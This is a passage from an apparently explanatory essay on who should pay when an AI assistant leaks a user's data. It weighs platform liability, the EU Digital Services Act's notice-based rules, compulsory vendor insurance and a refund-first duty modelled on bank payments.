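This rule could also discourage safety checks. If Apple's proposed broker inspected every message and missed some leaks, victims could argue that its interface had failed. A simpler interface that checked nothing would give them fewer grounds to sue. The law would therefore have to specify the checks every platform must perform, such as user confirmation before an assistant writes to an unknown number.

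The EU's Digital Services Act already applies liability after a warning to online content. A hosting service is generally not liable for users' illegal material until it knows about it, and it stays protected if it then acts promptly. This encourages services to remove lawful material when they receive a complaint, because checking the complaint takes more work than removing the material. A platform that sells its own assistant has a stronger incentive to act without checking, since suspending a rival may bring it customers. Competitors could also send false warnings about one another.

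A combination would avoid the worst effects. The platform would always pay for faults in its own interface, including required checks it failed to perform. It would pay for a rival's failures only if it ignored a warning that an independent tester could reproduce. If it suspended an assistant without such evidence, it would have to compensate the vendor. For its own assistant, it would have the same liability as any other vendor.

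Compulsory insurance could protect victims if a small vendor went bankrupt. In the example, the vendor's insurance would cost at least €4.50 per user each year to cover the 90 leaks that the platform's interface did not cause. If the vendor switched to a model that leaked a tenth as often, the minimum would fall to about 45 cents. This would give insurers a reason to study test results and vendors a reason to choose safer models. But insurers have little data on rare failures, so they might overcharge new vendors or refuse to cover them.

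The friend should not have to wait while these companies argue about the cause. European banks generally have to refund an unauthorised payment promptly, unless they suspect the customer of fraud, and deal with the other companies afterwards. The assistant's vendor could have a similar duty to compensate the friend first and then recover the money from whichever company caused the leak. That would give the vendor a reason to keep good records, because without them it would bear the whole loss.
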